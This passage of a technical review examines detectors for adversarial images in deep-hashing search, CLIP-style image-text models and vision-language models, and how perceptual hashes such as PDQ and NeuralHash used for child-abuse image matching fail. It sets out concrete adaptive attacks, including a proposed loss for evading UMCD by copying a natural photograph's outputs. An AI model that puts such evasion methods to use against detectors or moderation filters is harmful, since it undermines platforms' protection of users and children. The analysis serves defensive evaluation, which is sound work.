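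It is also doubtful that these detectors would help much against small perturbations. "Digital attack" in this work mostly means deepfakes and face swaps, which replace large parts of the picture. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two deepfake detectors on adversarial make-up, which generative networks also produce, and the AUC ranged from 52.5% to 88.2%. They suggest that the networks behind deepfakes and adversarial make-up leave very different fingerprints. A joint detector would probably need adversarial faces in its training data, and would then have the same difficulty with unfamiliar attacks as the detectors that Deb and colleagues retested.

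Some attacks no longer fit either category. Kilany and Mahfouz describe ProjAttacker, which projects a changing adversarial pattern onto a living face. Because the person is live and the photograph is unedited, an anti-spoofing model and a detector that looks for editing traces may both miss the attack. The survey also describes Echo-FAS, a liveness check that uses a phone's speaker and microphone to examine the face by sound. Altering pixels cannot change an echo, so this might stop an attacker who holds up a print or a screen. It would presumably not stop ProjAttacker, since the face is real, and a platform that receives only an uploaded file cannot use it.

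## A detector for image search by deep hashing

Image search by deep hashing rounds every number in an image's embedding to +1 or −1 before comparing images, whereas a face matcher compares embeddings directly. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some attacks leave a trace in this rounding, and they made checking for it one of three tests in their detector, UMCD. They presented UMCD at the SecureComm security conference in October 2023, and as far as they knew it was the first unsupervised defence for deep hashing.

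UMCD is unsupervised, meaning that it needs no adversarial images for training. It computes three numbers for each query and compares each one with a threshold set on natural images. It therefore can't overfit to a training set of attacks, as several of the face detectors did. But Xiao and colleagues chose the three numbers by studying how particular attacks behave, so an attack that behaves differently might still evade detection.

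### From network output to binary code

For an image x, the network outputs K numbers f(x), each between −1 and 1, and the code h(x) keeps only their signs. The quantisation loss is the total amount by which this rounding changes the output:

Q(x) = Σ |h(x)ᵢ − f(x)ᵢ|.

With four bits, for example, an output of (0.9, −0.8, 0.95, −0.7) becomes the code (1, −1, 1, −1), and the quantisation loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.65.

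A high quantisation loss makes codes unreliable, because outputs of 0.02 and −0.02 are almost the same but round to opposite bits. Engineers therefore train the network to minimise the sum of a similarity loss, which gives similar images nearby codes, and a small multiple of the quantisation loss, Q. Training can't bring Q to zero for every image, so natural photographs still have some quantisation loss.

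These experiments used Central Similarity Quantization (CSQ) for hashing. Before training, CSQ assigns each category a code, keeping the codes well separated. It then trains the network to give each image a code close to its category's.

### A query with no near neighbours

The first test is aimed at untargeted attacks, and looks for queries whose codes have ended up far from everything in the database. It takes the k nearest results, H, and averages their Hamming distances from the query:

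C₁(x) = (1/k) Σ d(h(x), h(r)), summed over the results r in H.

The system rejects the query if C₁ is above a threshold. The search retrieves these results anyway, so the test adds almost no computation.

Xiao and colleagues worked out how large the distance should be in an ideal case, where all images in a category share one code and the codes are as far apart as possible. For any single bit, half of the categories then have +1 and half have −1. With C categories, two different categories disagree on that bit with probability

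p = C / (2(C − 1)),

which is 25 pairs out of 45 when there are ten categories, and close to ½ when there are many.

Suppose codes have 64 bits and there are many categories. The codes of two categories then differ at about 32 positions. A fully successful untargeted attack flips all 64 bits of x's code, so the code of x′ agrees with another category's code exactly where x's code disagreed with it, and the distance between them is 64 − 32 = 32 on average. The standard deviation is √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4, so 99.7% of distances fall within three standard deviations of the mean, between 20 and 44. A natural query in this ideal system would be at distance 0 from its own category.

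The test uses only the closest results, so the distance to the nearest category matters more than the distance to a typical one. With 100 categories, the nearest of the other 99 would usually be about 22 bits away, which is still easy to tell from 0. Real codes are less regular than this, and real attacks don't flip every bit.

A natural photograph of something the database doesn't contain would also have no near neighbours, and C₁ could reject it. The false positive rates in the paper come from standard test collections, where queries and database images belong to the same categories. A public search engine gets more unusual queries, so it might need a looser threshold.

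### An output that is too clean

An attacker can pass the first test by making x′ hash to the code of another category, as targeted attacks already do. To detect these images, the second test computes the quantisation loss, C₂(x) = Q(x), and rejects the query if the loss is suspiciously *low*.

The reason lies in how attackers get around the sign step. They replace the true Hamming distance to the target code t with a smooth version,

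½ (K − f(x′) · t).

Suppose the target is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the output has reached (0.9, −0.8, 0.95, −0.7). Every sign matches, so the true distance is 0 and the attack has succeeded. But the smooth distance is still ½(4 − 3.35) = 0.325, so the search continues, pushing each output towards +1 or −1. This 0.325 is half the quantisation loss Q computed above. Whenever all the signs match, the smooth distance the attacker is minimising equals Q/2, so a long search drives Q towards zero.

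On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues found that quantisation loss clearly separated targeted attacks, which clustered around zero, from natural images. The test also identified about 60% of untargeted attacks. The others' loss did not reach zero, apparently because an untargeted attack can ruin the search results well before it has flipped every bit.

The test is ingenious, but the trace it detects comes from the attacker's loss function rather than from the wrong hash code itself. An attacker who stopped once the signs matched by a modest margin would have no reason to leave this trace. Carlini and Wagner's warning against mistaking the artefacts of one attack for properties of adversarial examples in general applies here too.

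### A code that changes under blur

The third test runs the search network twice, once on the image and once on a blurred copy b(x), and measures how far apart the two outputs are:

C₃(x) = ½ (K − f(b(x)) · f(x)).

The blur is the averaging filter that Li and Li proposed in 2017. As in feature squeezing, it removes detail that a perturbation depends on, so it should change an adversarial image's hash code more than a natural image's.

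A query has to pass all three tests. The third doubles the number of searches, but the system can process the image and its blurred copy together, and the average time per query stayed under 50 milliseconds.

### Results against unaware attackers

The main experiment used four image datasets, a ResNet50 network, and gradient attacks with a budget of 8/255. Xiao and colleagues also adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to hashing, but only in an untargeted form. The targeted form rarely succeeded because it had to get every bit right, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only a few logits.

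They compared UMCD with detectors designed for classifiers. One was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses an image's distances to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the data spread in around it. Two were versions of feature squeezing, one with a median filter and one with non-local means, a filter that averages similar patches from across the picture. The table shows the share of adversarial images each detector missed at a 5% false positive rate. "C&W" is the adapted Carlini and Wagner attack.

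| Detector | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, C&W | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 14.90% | 4.00% | 12.16% | 21.78% | 6.40% | 75.95% |
| Squeezing, median | 13.40% | 54.30% | 2.40% | 8.54% | 19.20% | 1.41% |
| Squeezing, non-local means | 18.80% | 18.10% | 14.41% | 2.62% | 3.40% | 8.02% |
| Averaging blur | 11.60% | 26.90% | 2.40% | 0.76% | 4.54% | 0.94% |
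| UMCD | 7.50% | 0.40% | 0.15% | 0.42% | 0.34% | 0.47% |

UMCD had the lowest miss rate in every column. On ImageNet, the plain blur was nearly as good against untargeted attacks, so most of UMCD's gain there was on targeted ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks resist blurring because they take more steps and end up deeper inside the wrong region. LID did well against most targeted attacks but missed three-quarters of the C&W images on ImageNet. Its results also depended heavily on which network layers supplied the features.

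On MS-COCO and NUSWIDE, whose photographs can each have several labels, UMCD missed none of the untargeted attacks and just over 1% of the targeted ones. LID did better in one case, missing 0.08% of targeted attacks on NUSWIDE, compared with 1.29% for UMCD.

A second experiment, with a budget of 32, measured what each test contributes. The table gives detection rates.

| Tests used | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | MS-COCO, untargeted | MS-COCO, targeted |
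|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 81.6% | 74.6% | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| Blur and distance | 98.7% | 75.8% | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| Blur and quantisation | 81.7% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| All three | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 97.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the distance test catches untargeted attacks and the quantisation test catches targeted ones, as intended. On MS-COCO and NUSWIDE, the distance test added nothing to the other two, although Xiao and colleagues call all three indispensable. Perhaps photographs with several labels have more widely scattered codes, so a large distance from the nearest results is less unusual.

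### The designers' own adaptive attack

All of these attackers were unaware of the detector. Xiao and colleagues then tried a perfect-knowledge attacker who answers each test with its own term in the loss. The attacker minimises

L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃,

where

- L₁ is the smooth distance from f(x′) to the code of some other natural image, so that the query has near neighbours;
- L₂ is −Q(x′), so that the quantisation loss goes up;
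- L₃ is the distance between the outputs for x′ and its blurred copy.

They fixed λ₂ at 0.3 or 3 and varied λ₁ from 0 to 0.03. The attacker did best at λ₁ = 0.01, where the detection rate fell to about 40%, but only about 45% of attempts at that setting produced an adversarial image. The other tests became harder to pass as one became easier.

The two percentages don't determine how many attacks get through. It seems most likely that UMCD caught 40% of the images that fooled the search, in which case 0.45 × 0.60 = 27% of all attempts both fooled the search and passed the detector. If the 40% refers to all attempts, including those that failed to fool the search, then 60% passed the detector and 45% fooled the search, and the share that did both could be anywhere from 5% to 45%. The accompanying text doesn't give the false positive rate or the perturbation budget for this test, and either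 could change the result considerably.

Even a 27% success rate is worse for the defender than it sounds, because an attacker with perfect knowledge has a copy of the detector and can check every image before submitting it. Failed attempts use computing time, but the search engine never receives them. If a seller wants an advertisement to appear under the wrong search term and doesn't mind which product photograph carries it, they would need to try about four photographs on average. Someone who needs one particular photograph to work has poorer odds, though they could try again with a different target code or starting point.

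An appendix reports a further adaptive test on all four collections, with a budget of 32, λ₁ = 0.0075 and higher allowed false positive rates.

| Collection | Averaging blur alone, 10% false positives | UMCD, 10% false positives | UMCD, 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.2% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| MS-COCO | 0.4% | 46.5% | 67.4% |
| NUSWIDE | 0.6% | 62.0% | 79.0% |

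UMCD's average detection rate is 73.1% at 10% false positives and 84.0% at 20%. Xiao and colleagues call the method robust against the strongest white-box attackers. That is hard to accept, because more than half of the adversarial images on MS-COCO passed the filter even when it rejected one natural query in ten. The appendix doesn't show how many attempts produced a working adversarial image, so these results can't be converted into a share of attempts either. It is also unclear why the detection rate was about 40% in the first test but 95.6% on CIFAR-10 here, at a similar λ₁.

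### Was the attack strong enough?

The blur test alone caught almost nothing once the attacker knew about it, much as Carlini and Wagner found with Li and Li's blur in 2017. The distance test should do little to stop an attacker already aiming at a real image's code. Most of UMCD's resistance in the appendix therefore probably comes from the quantisation test, which the attack handles badly.

Once every sign matches the target, L₁ equals Q/2 and L₂ equals −Q. Leaving the third term aside, the attacker is minimising

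(½ − λ₁) Q.

If the factor in front is positive, the search drives Q to zero and the quantisation test flags the image. If it is negative, the search drives Q as high as it can, which means outputs near 0, where bits flip easily and the target code falls apart. Nothing in the formula makes the search stop at an ordinary value of Q. (With λ₁ no higher than 0.03, the factor would always be positive. The code behind the experiments presumably scales the terms differently, for example by averaging the distance over the bits, but that only changes the value of λ₁ at which the sign switches.)

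This would explain why Xiao and colleagues found the loss so hard to optimise, and why successful images became scarcer as detection fell. But an image can have both the right code and a normal quantisation loss, as every natural image does. If each of 64 outputs has the right sign and a size of 0.9, the code is perfect and Q is 6.4. An attacker could penalise Q only while it is below the detector's threshold. That would avoid the wasted perturbation that Bryniarski and colleagues found with weighted sums.

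A more direct attack would copy a natural photograph. All three of UMCD's numbers depend on just two things, the output for the image and the output for its blurred copy. (The distance test also uses the database, which is the same for every query.) So an attacker could pick a natural photograph r from the target category and minimise

‖f(x′) − f(r)‖² + ‖f(b(x′)) − f(b(r))‖².

If both differences become small enough, x′ gets nearly the same three scores as r, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate passes 95% of natural photographs. With 64-bit codes, the attacker has to match 128 numbers but can adjust 150,528 pixel values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea to defeat Roth's detector, copying the logits of a natural image.

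Nobody seems to have tested whether this would work on UMCD within a budget of 8. The evidence that UMCD resists adaptive attackers consists of the two experiments its designers ran.

### Newer attacks on hashing

UMCD has attracted little attention. The online catalogue Awesome Learning to Hash listed one citation for Xiao and colleagues' paper in late 2025, and there seems to be no published attack on the detector and no direct successor. Attacks on deep hashing have changed a good deal since the paper appeared.

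In *HUANG*, Huang and Shen (2025) built a targeted attack from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step, the attack nudges the image towards both the target category and the original photograph. They measured how well the search results matched the target category, with 100% being a perfect score. For 32-bit CSQ codes on FLICKR-25K, a collection of multi-label photographs, the score was 52.2% without an attack, 61.4% with the best earlier attack in the comparison and 73.6% with theirs.

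Huang and Shen also passed the adversarial images through JPEG compression, feature squeezing and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise. These defences weakened earlier attacks a lot, but this one only a little. Huang and Shen didn't test a detector. But if squeezing an image barely changes its search results, blurring it probably won't change its hash code much either, so UMCD's third test may be less useful against this attack. The quantisation test could still work, since this attack also pulls the output towards a binary target code.

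The same goes for Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiffHash*. Their attack alters a compressed internal representation of the photograph, guided by a written description of the target image. They tested it on CSQ with a ResNet-50 network, the same combination that UMCD protected. On MS-COCO with 64-bit codes, the score for the target category rose from 20.2% to 61.5%. They treat quantisation error as an obstacle for the attacker and train their target vectors to have values close to +1 or −1, so their images may show the unnaturally low quantisation loss that UMCD looks for, which would be easy to test.

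Untargeted attacks have also advanced. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) argues that the field had no reliable attack for comparing defences, and proposes one that uses a code representing the content of the original image. The untargeted attack in UMCD's tests instead moves away from the image's own code.

Some attacks don't alter the query image, so UMCD or any other query filter would have nothing to detect. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) describes an attacker who poisons the hashing network's training data, after which a natural photograph brings up the wrong results.

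The quantisation test also doesn't work for search engines that compare continuous embeddings, because they have no rounding step. Attackers of these systems can make their images less conspicuous, too. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained the network that produces the perturbations against a second network meant to tell perturbed images from real ones. The perturbations ended up mostly in textured or prominent areas, such as edges and key parts of the body, and seldom in plain areas like the sky.

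### Detect or retrain?

Xiao and colleagues turned to detection partly because adversarial training had worked badly for them. They tried a fast version of it, designed for classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and measured mean average precision, which is 1 when the search ranks every relevant image first. Without this training, the network scored 0.854 on natural queries and 0.033 under a 100-step attack. The best of the retrained networks scored only 0.130 under attack, and its score on natural queries fell to 0.769.

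Most other researchers have kept to retraining, using methods designed for hashing. *CgAT* (2022) computes a central code that represents an image's content, generates adversarial images whose codes are as far from it as possible, and trains the network to move those codes back toward it. It reports a significant improvement in resistance to severe perturbations, so the poor results above may be due more to the borrowed method than to adversarial training for hashing in general. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) continues this approach, and *FPAD* (2025) extends it to hashing systems that search across images and text.

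## Detectors for models that match images with text

People searching a photo library usually type words, so the system has to compare images with text. Image–text models do this with two networks, f and g, which turn an image and a caption into embeddings of the same length. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, belongs to a family trained on an enormous number of image–caption pairs (*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). For each batch of pairs, training raises the cosine similarity cos(f(x), g(t)) between each image and its own caption and lowers it for every wrong pairing, of which a batch of 100 pairs contains 9,900.

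Once CLIP is trained, a search engine can use it to rank images by their similarity to a typed query, or captions by their similarity to an image. CLIP can also classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A designer writes one caption per label, such as "a photo of a dog", and the system picks the caption closest to the image.

### Making an image match the wrong words

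Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 to "a photo of a ship". An attacker who wants the photograph to match the ship caption, t, can use projected gradient descent to increase cos(f(x′), g(t)) until that caption scores higher. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes attacks of this kind on two models that embed sound as well as images, and a black-box version that worked on Amazon's commercial Titan embedding. The attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding is for, because the same altered image can mislead a classifier, a search engine and a program that generates text from pictures.

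An attacker can also make one image match many queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports an image, perturbed using 100 random queries, that became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 other queries. No natural image was the top result for more than 102. A spammer could plant such a perturbed image in the database.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) uses generative models to purify images altered in this way. Two detectors from 2026 look for the perturbation in the model's own representations instead.

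### An image's neighbourhood

GeoDetect, from July 2026, compares a submitted image's embedding with a batch of natural ones. It is based on the hypothesis that natural embeddings lie near a fairly thin, curved surface in the embedding space, and that an attack pushes an image off it. GeoDetect reports that adversarial embeddings in CLIP varied more in directions where natural embeddings vary little. Hendrycks and Gimpel had looked for much the same pattern in pixels in 2016.

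One of GeoDetect's scores is nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far away the closest natural embeddings are. Another is local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. LID works backwards from the distances to estimate m. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

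LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ).

The table gives three invented examples with k = 4.

| Image | Distances to neighbours | Mean distance | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Perturbed, A | 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Perturbed, B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Image A's neighbours are all at about the same distance, which is typical of a space with many dimensions, so its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high. Image B is twice as far from everything as the natural image is, but it has the same LID because LID depends only on the ratios between distances. A detector based on LID would therefore miss image B, and one based on nearest-neighbour distance might miss image A.

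Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, first used LID on adversarial examples. They reasoned that an attack can leave the surface in many directions at once because it can change every pixel. To illustrate the benefit of LID, they compared two points with the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same mean distance to those neighbours and the same kernel density, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36. They could separate adversarial images from natural ones by computing LID from a batch of only 100 images.

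LID proved easy to evade. Ma and colleagues added a penalty for high LID to an attack, which then never succeeded because its gradients were a poor guide. They were computed from the image's current nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. An attacker could instead ignore LID and look for images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Such images cut one classifier's accuracy to 2% at a budget of 0.015, about four brightness levels, and an LID detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of natural images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found LID ineffective against adversarial images made on a different network. In deep hashing, LID was a weak baseline against some attacks.

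### GeoDetect against unaware attackers

The GeoDetect paper tested the detector on four models. Two were versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image network and the other with a ViT-B/16 transformer. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, add a third network that fuses the image and text into a joint representation. The attacks took ten steps within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Sep-Attack perturbs the image and the caption separately, while Co-Attack perturbs them together and may change one word or part of a word in the caption. Both attacks push an embedding away from its original position without aiming for a particular new one.

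In zero-shot classification with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, LID and nearest-neighbour distance both had an AUC above 99% on all five image collections, including ImageNet. An existing test based on how strongly CLIP prefers one label had an AUC as low as 41%.

The retrieval tests used Flickr30k and COCO, two collections in which each photograph has five captions. Nearest-neighbour distance scored at least 99.5% on both versions of CLIP. At a threshold that caught 95% of attacks on COCO, it flagged at most 1.3% of natural images.

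The detector failed on attacks that targeted the fused representation, with an AUC of 55% to 57% on ALBEF and 33% to 34% on TCL. An AUC below 50% means that the adversarial images tended to have closer neighbours than the natural ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The theory includes a proof that an adversarial embedding is further, on average, from randomly chosen natural embeddings if it lies more than three times as far off the surface as natural ones do. The proof must also depend on its other assumptions, such as that the embeddings follow bell-curve distributions, because being off the surface can't be enough by itself. For example, the centre of a circle with radius 1 is well off the circle, but its average distance to points on the circle is 1, compared with about 1.27 for a point on the circle. Perhaps the attacks on TCL moved embeddings towards the middle in a similar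 way.

The designers calibrated the detector on 80% of a mixture of natural and adversarial images and tested it on the other 20%, so the test attacks were of the same kind as those used for calibration. An attack that makes an image match a chosen caption, or turns it into a hub, might leave a different trace.

### Attackers who know about GeoDetect

In the first adaptive test, the attacker raises the model's loss while lowering the detector's score, by maximising

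L(x′) − 0.1 · score(x′).

The attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the score and how the defender set the threshold. But the attacker and the defender compute the score on different batches of natural images. The table gives the AUC before and after the attacker adapts. The attack targets the fused representation in the last two rows and the image embedding alone in the others.

| Model | Neighbour distance, Flickr30k | Neighbour distance, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
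|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 100.0% → 67.8% | 100.0% → 74.5% | 98.5% → 83.8% | 99.5% → 93.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 100.0% → 61.2% | 100.0% → 68.4% | 99.4% → 31.6% | 100.0% → 83.8% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% → 51.4% | 98.5% → 71.5% | 95.0% → 71.8% | 91.8% → 89.9% |
| TCL | 96.1% → 51.3% | 98.0% → 74.2% | 90.9% → 77.2% | 89.3% → 88.7% |
| ALBEF, fused | 54.8% → 49.8% | 57.0% → 69.9% | 74.3% → 89.8% | 79.9% → 92.3% |
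| TCL, fused | 32.9% → 50.6% | 33.9% → 74.0% | 84.7% → 91.8% | 84.0% → 94.6% |

GeoDetect's designers conclude that it remains robust on all four models. The table doesn't support that for nearest-neighbour distance, which was no better than guessing on ALBEF and TCL with Flickr30k. LID performed better, especially on COCO, but its AUC fell to 31.6% on the ViT version of CLIP, which means it tended to score adversarial images as more natural than real photographs.

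Even the better LID results may be partly due to a weak attack. In the fused rows, adapting to LID made the images easier to detect, so an attacker could have done better by keeping the original images. Part of the change may come from the reference batch, which had 64 images in the main tests on these models and 32 here. For CLIP, the attacker computed LID from 20 neighbours while the detector used 100, so the attack lowered a somewhat different value from the one the detector measured. The weight was also fixed at 0.1, which risks perturbation waste.

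This attacker had nearly full knowledge but lacked the defender's reference batch, which a perfect-knowledge attacker would have. If the defender draws a new batch for every image, nobody can know it in advance, so the attacker should lower the average score over many batches. Carlini and Wagner defeated the dropout detector in a similar way, by averaging over many random copies of the network.

The second test uses the selective attack from *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, which switches between fooling the model and passing the detector. GeoDetect's designers report that the detector remained robust against it and give the figures in an appendix. Even strong figures there wouldn't offset the worst results in the table, because an attacker can choose whichever method works better. Switching also doesn't fix the problem with LID's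 gradient, so a failed attack may not show that the detector is hard to evade.

The first test attacked the two scores one at a time, so a defender could flag an image if either score is too high. But He et al. defeated a combination of three detectors with little extra work.

### Looking for attack features

Some vision-language models answer in words, and an attacker can make them describe something that isn't in the picture. Earlier detectors for such models include MirrorCheck, which generates a new image from the model's caption and compares it with the original. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that examines the model's internal activations. It was tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which describes images rather than matching them against references. Its image network is like CLIP's, though, so the same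 method could presumably filter images for a matcher.

The image network divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of 32,768 learned features, at most 64 of them active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original list from those. Because so few can be active, each feature tends to stand for a pattern that recurs across images, such as a texture or a type of object. SAEgis uses the features as follows:

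1. Train the autoencoder on 500,000 ordinary samples.
2. Run 800 natural and 100 adversarial images through the model. For each image, give every feature a score equal to its highest activation times ln(1 + n), where n is the number of patches on which it is active.
3. For each feature, subtract its average score on natural images from its average on adversarial ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest differences.
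4. For a new image, count how many of the 256 are active on each patch, and average over the patches.
5. Flag the image if this average exceeds the threshold.

The logarithm keeps the scores of widespread features from dwarfing those of local ones. A feature whose highest activation is 5 scores 11.5 if it is active on nine patches and 23.1 if it is active on 100.

SAEgis computes the average count for each of 100 more natural images and sets the threshold at the value that only 2% of them exceed. This needs no adversarial images, but the threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring images, so the true false positive rate could easily be twice the intended 2%. The full version of SAEgis averages the counts from three layers, two early in the image network and one where that network connects to the language model.

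The designers also tried flagging images that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The reconstruction error was about the same for natural and adversarial images, so the useful signal is which features an attack activates.

### When the dataset or the attack changes

SAEgis caught 97% of attacks on average when the training and test images came from the same collection. In harder tests, it used features and a threshold chosen on one collection to detect attacks in another. Two of the collections, NIPS17 and LLaVA, contain everyday pictures, and the third contains medical images.

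Each test used 100 natural and 100 adversarial images. The table gives detection rates for FOA-Attack, with false positive rates (calculated from the published precision and recall) in brackets. The dense detector compares the model's ordinary internal numbers with the averages for natural and adversarial images. PIP prompts the model with an irrelevant question and classifies the resulting attention patterns.

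| Set up on → tested on | SAEgis | Dense | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → NIPS17 | 100% (1%) | 100% (2%) | 85% (2%) |
| NIPS17 → medical | 92% (1%) | 100% (4%) | 84% (2%) |
| LLaVA → medical | 93% (2%) | 100% (43%) | 83% (2%) |
| Medical → NIPS17 | 100% (22%) | 100% (78%) | 67% (2%) |
| Medical → LLaVA | 99% (16%) | 100% (96%) | 28% (2%) |

SAEgis handled the change of images best, but a threshold meant to flag 2% of unattacked images flagged 22% of them after the switch from medical to everyday pictures. Everyday pictures activate more of the chosen features even without an attack. Resetting the threshold on unattacked images from the new source would probably fix most of this, but the detector would miss more attacks. Wan and Yang found the same trade-off on satellite images with GeoLID, which, judging by its name, is GeoDetect's LID score.

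Changing the attack hurt SAEgis less, as long as it used all three layers. With features chosen using an older attack, SSA-CWA, it caught between 90% and 99% of images made with two newer ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. When it used only the layer next to the language model, it caught between 28% and 58%. The dense detector did just as well as SAEgis in this test when both used three layers, so the sparse features helped only when the dataset changed.

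The two newer attacks activate nearly the same features, so they hardly count as separate tests. The designers had also chosen the layers and the number of features using FOA-Attack tests that moved from NIPS17 to medical images, so FOA-Attack was not entirely new to the detector, even in the tests that treat it as unfamiliar.

The paper reports no adaptive attack, so these results all apply to zero-knowledge attackers. The obvious adaptive attack would penalise the activations of the 256 features, or steer all the activations in the three layers towards those of a natural photograph. The designers plan to release their autoencoders, and an attacker could probably recover most of the 256 features by repeating the selection with their own adversarial images.

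### Cost and evidence

Both detectors add little computation to a model that has to process the image anyway. For an embedding of 512 numbers, comparing an image with GeoDetect's batch of 128 takes about 65,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the work of computing the embedding. SAEgis runs three autoencoders on every patch, and these have to be trained first and retrained for each new model.

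SAEgis needs examples of an attack to choose its features, although ten adversarial images were enough for reasonable results in one test. GeoDetect's nearest-neighbour distance needs no attack examples, and a defender could set its threshold on natural images alone. GeoDetect's LID version does need attack examples, because it trains a classifier on the scores.

GeoDetect was tested on images pushed away from their correct captions, as an evader would do. SAEgis was tested on M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which steer an image towards a chosen target picture, so its tests are closer to false-match attacks. GeoDetect scored lowest against attackers who knew about the detector. SAEgis has the better results so far, but it has not been tested against such attackers.

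## Filters for matching uploads against known images

Large platforms check uploaded pictures against lists of known illegal images, especially images of child sexual abuse. Child safety organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keep these lists and give platforms only the perceptual hashes. A platform hashes each upload and looks for a listed hash within a set distance of the upload's hash. This method finds only images already on the list, as Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023) note in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*.

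None of the detectors described so far was published with tests on perceptual hashes. How much a detector could help depends on how these hashes fail, who can study them, and what happens after a match.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft's PhotoDNA (2009), which more than 70 companies use, produces a 1,152-bit hash for each image. Meta's PDQ (2019) produces 256 bits and Apple's NeuralHash (2021) produces 96, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024).

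Microsoft makes PhotoDNA's users sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders know little about how it works. PDQ, which is public, converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels and computes 256 numbers that describe the coarse pattern of light and dark. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0. NeuralHash is closer to deep hashing. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a further step compresses the list to 96 bits. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that a slightly cropped or resized copy should get exactly the same hash as the original.

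If each bit in the PDQ hashes of two unrelated images had an even, independent chance of matching, the distances would average 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The usual limit of 30 would then be 12 standard deviations below the average, and accidental matches would practically never happen. Hashes of real pictures are less random. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million pairs of photographs. PDQ's distances did centre on half the bits, but some distances occurred more often than chance would predict. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) reports that NeuralHash produced three false matches when 100 million harmless photographs were checked against NCMEC's list, whereas random bits would have produced none.

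A platform that raises its limit finds more edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures. In practice, platforms choose strict limits. Levy and Robinson (2022) explain in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that this reduces reviewers' workload and the intrusion into users' privacy. As a result, some edited copies go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to hide them.

### What security tests found

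Shubham Jain and colleagues tested evasion on more than a million images. According to McKeown and Buchanan's summary, they found that attackers could move altered copies so far from the originals that catching them would cause an unacceptable false positive rate. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) showed in *Squint Hard Enough* that an attacker can efficiently force a false match with both PhotoDNA and PDQ. Madden and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash under tighter limits and concluded that all three are considerably more robust than earlier work suggested.

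In July 2022, Levy and Robinson, who were technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency GCHQ, described current designs as "widely vulnerable" to adversarial attacks. Yet they knew of no real-world attack in over a decade of widespread use. The lack of known attacks is fairly reassuring about false matches, because a reviewer who opened a forged match would see a harmless picture and might well ask why it had matched. It is much less reassuring about evasion, because an altered copy that evades the hash leaves no match to investigate. The observation also covers only hashes that ran on companies' servers, and it predates the studies by Prokos and Madden.

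### Why the conclusions differ

The studies disagree partly because they set different limits on attackers. Madden and colleagues considered only attackers who can submit an image and see its hash, and allowed them at most 5,000 tries per image, while earlier studies had allowed up to eight million. Madden and colleagues chose that cap partly because the hashing programs ran slowly on their computers. They also rejected any result that distorted the picture beyond a fixed limit. The earlier forced matches they cite for comparison exceeded that limit by a factor of two to four.

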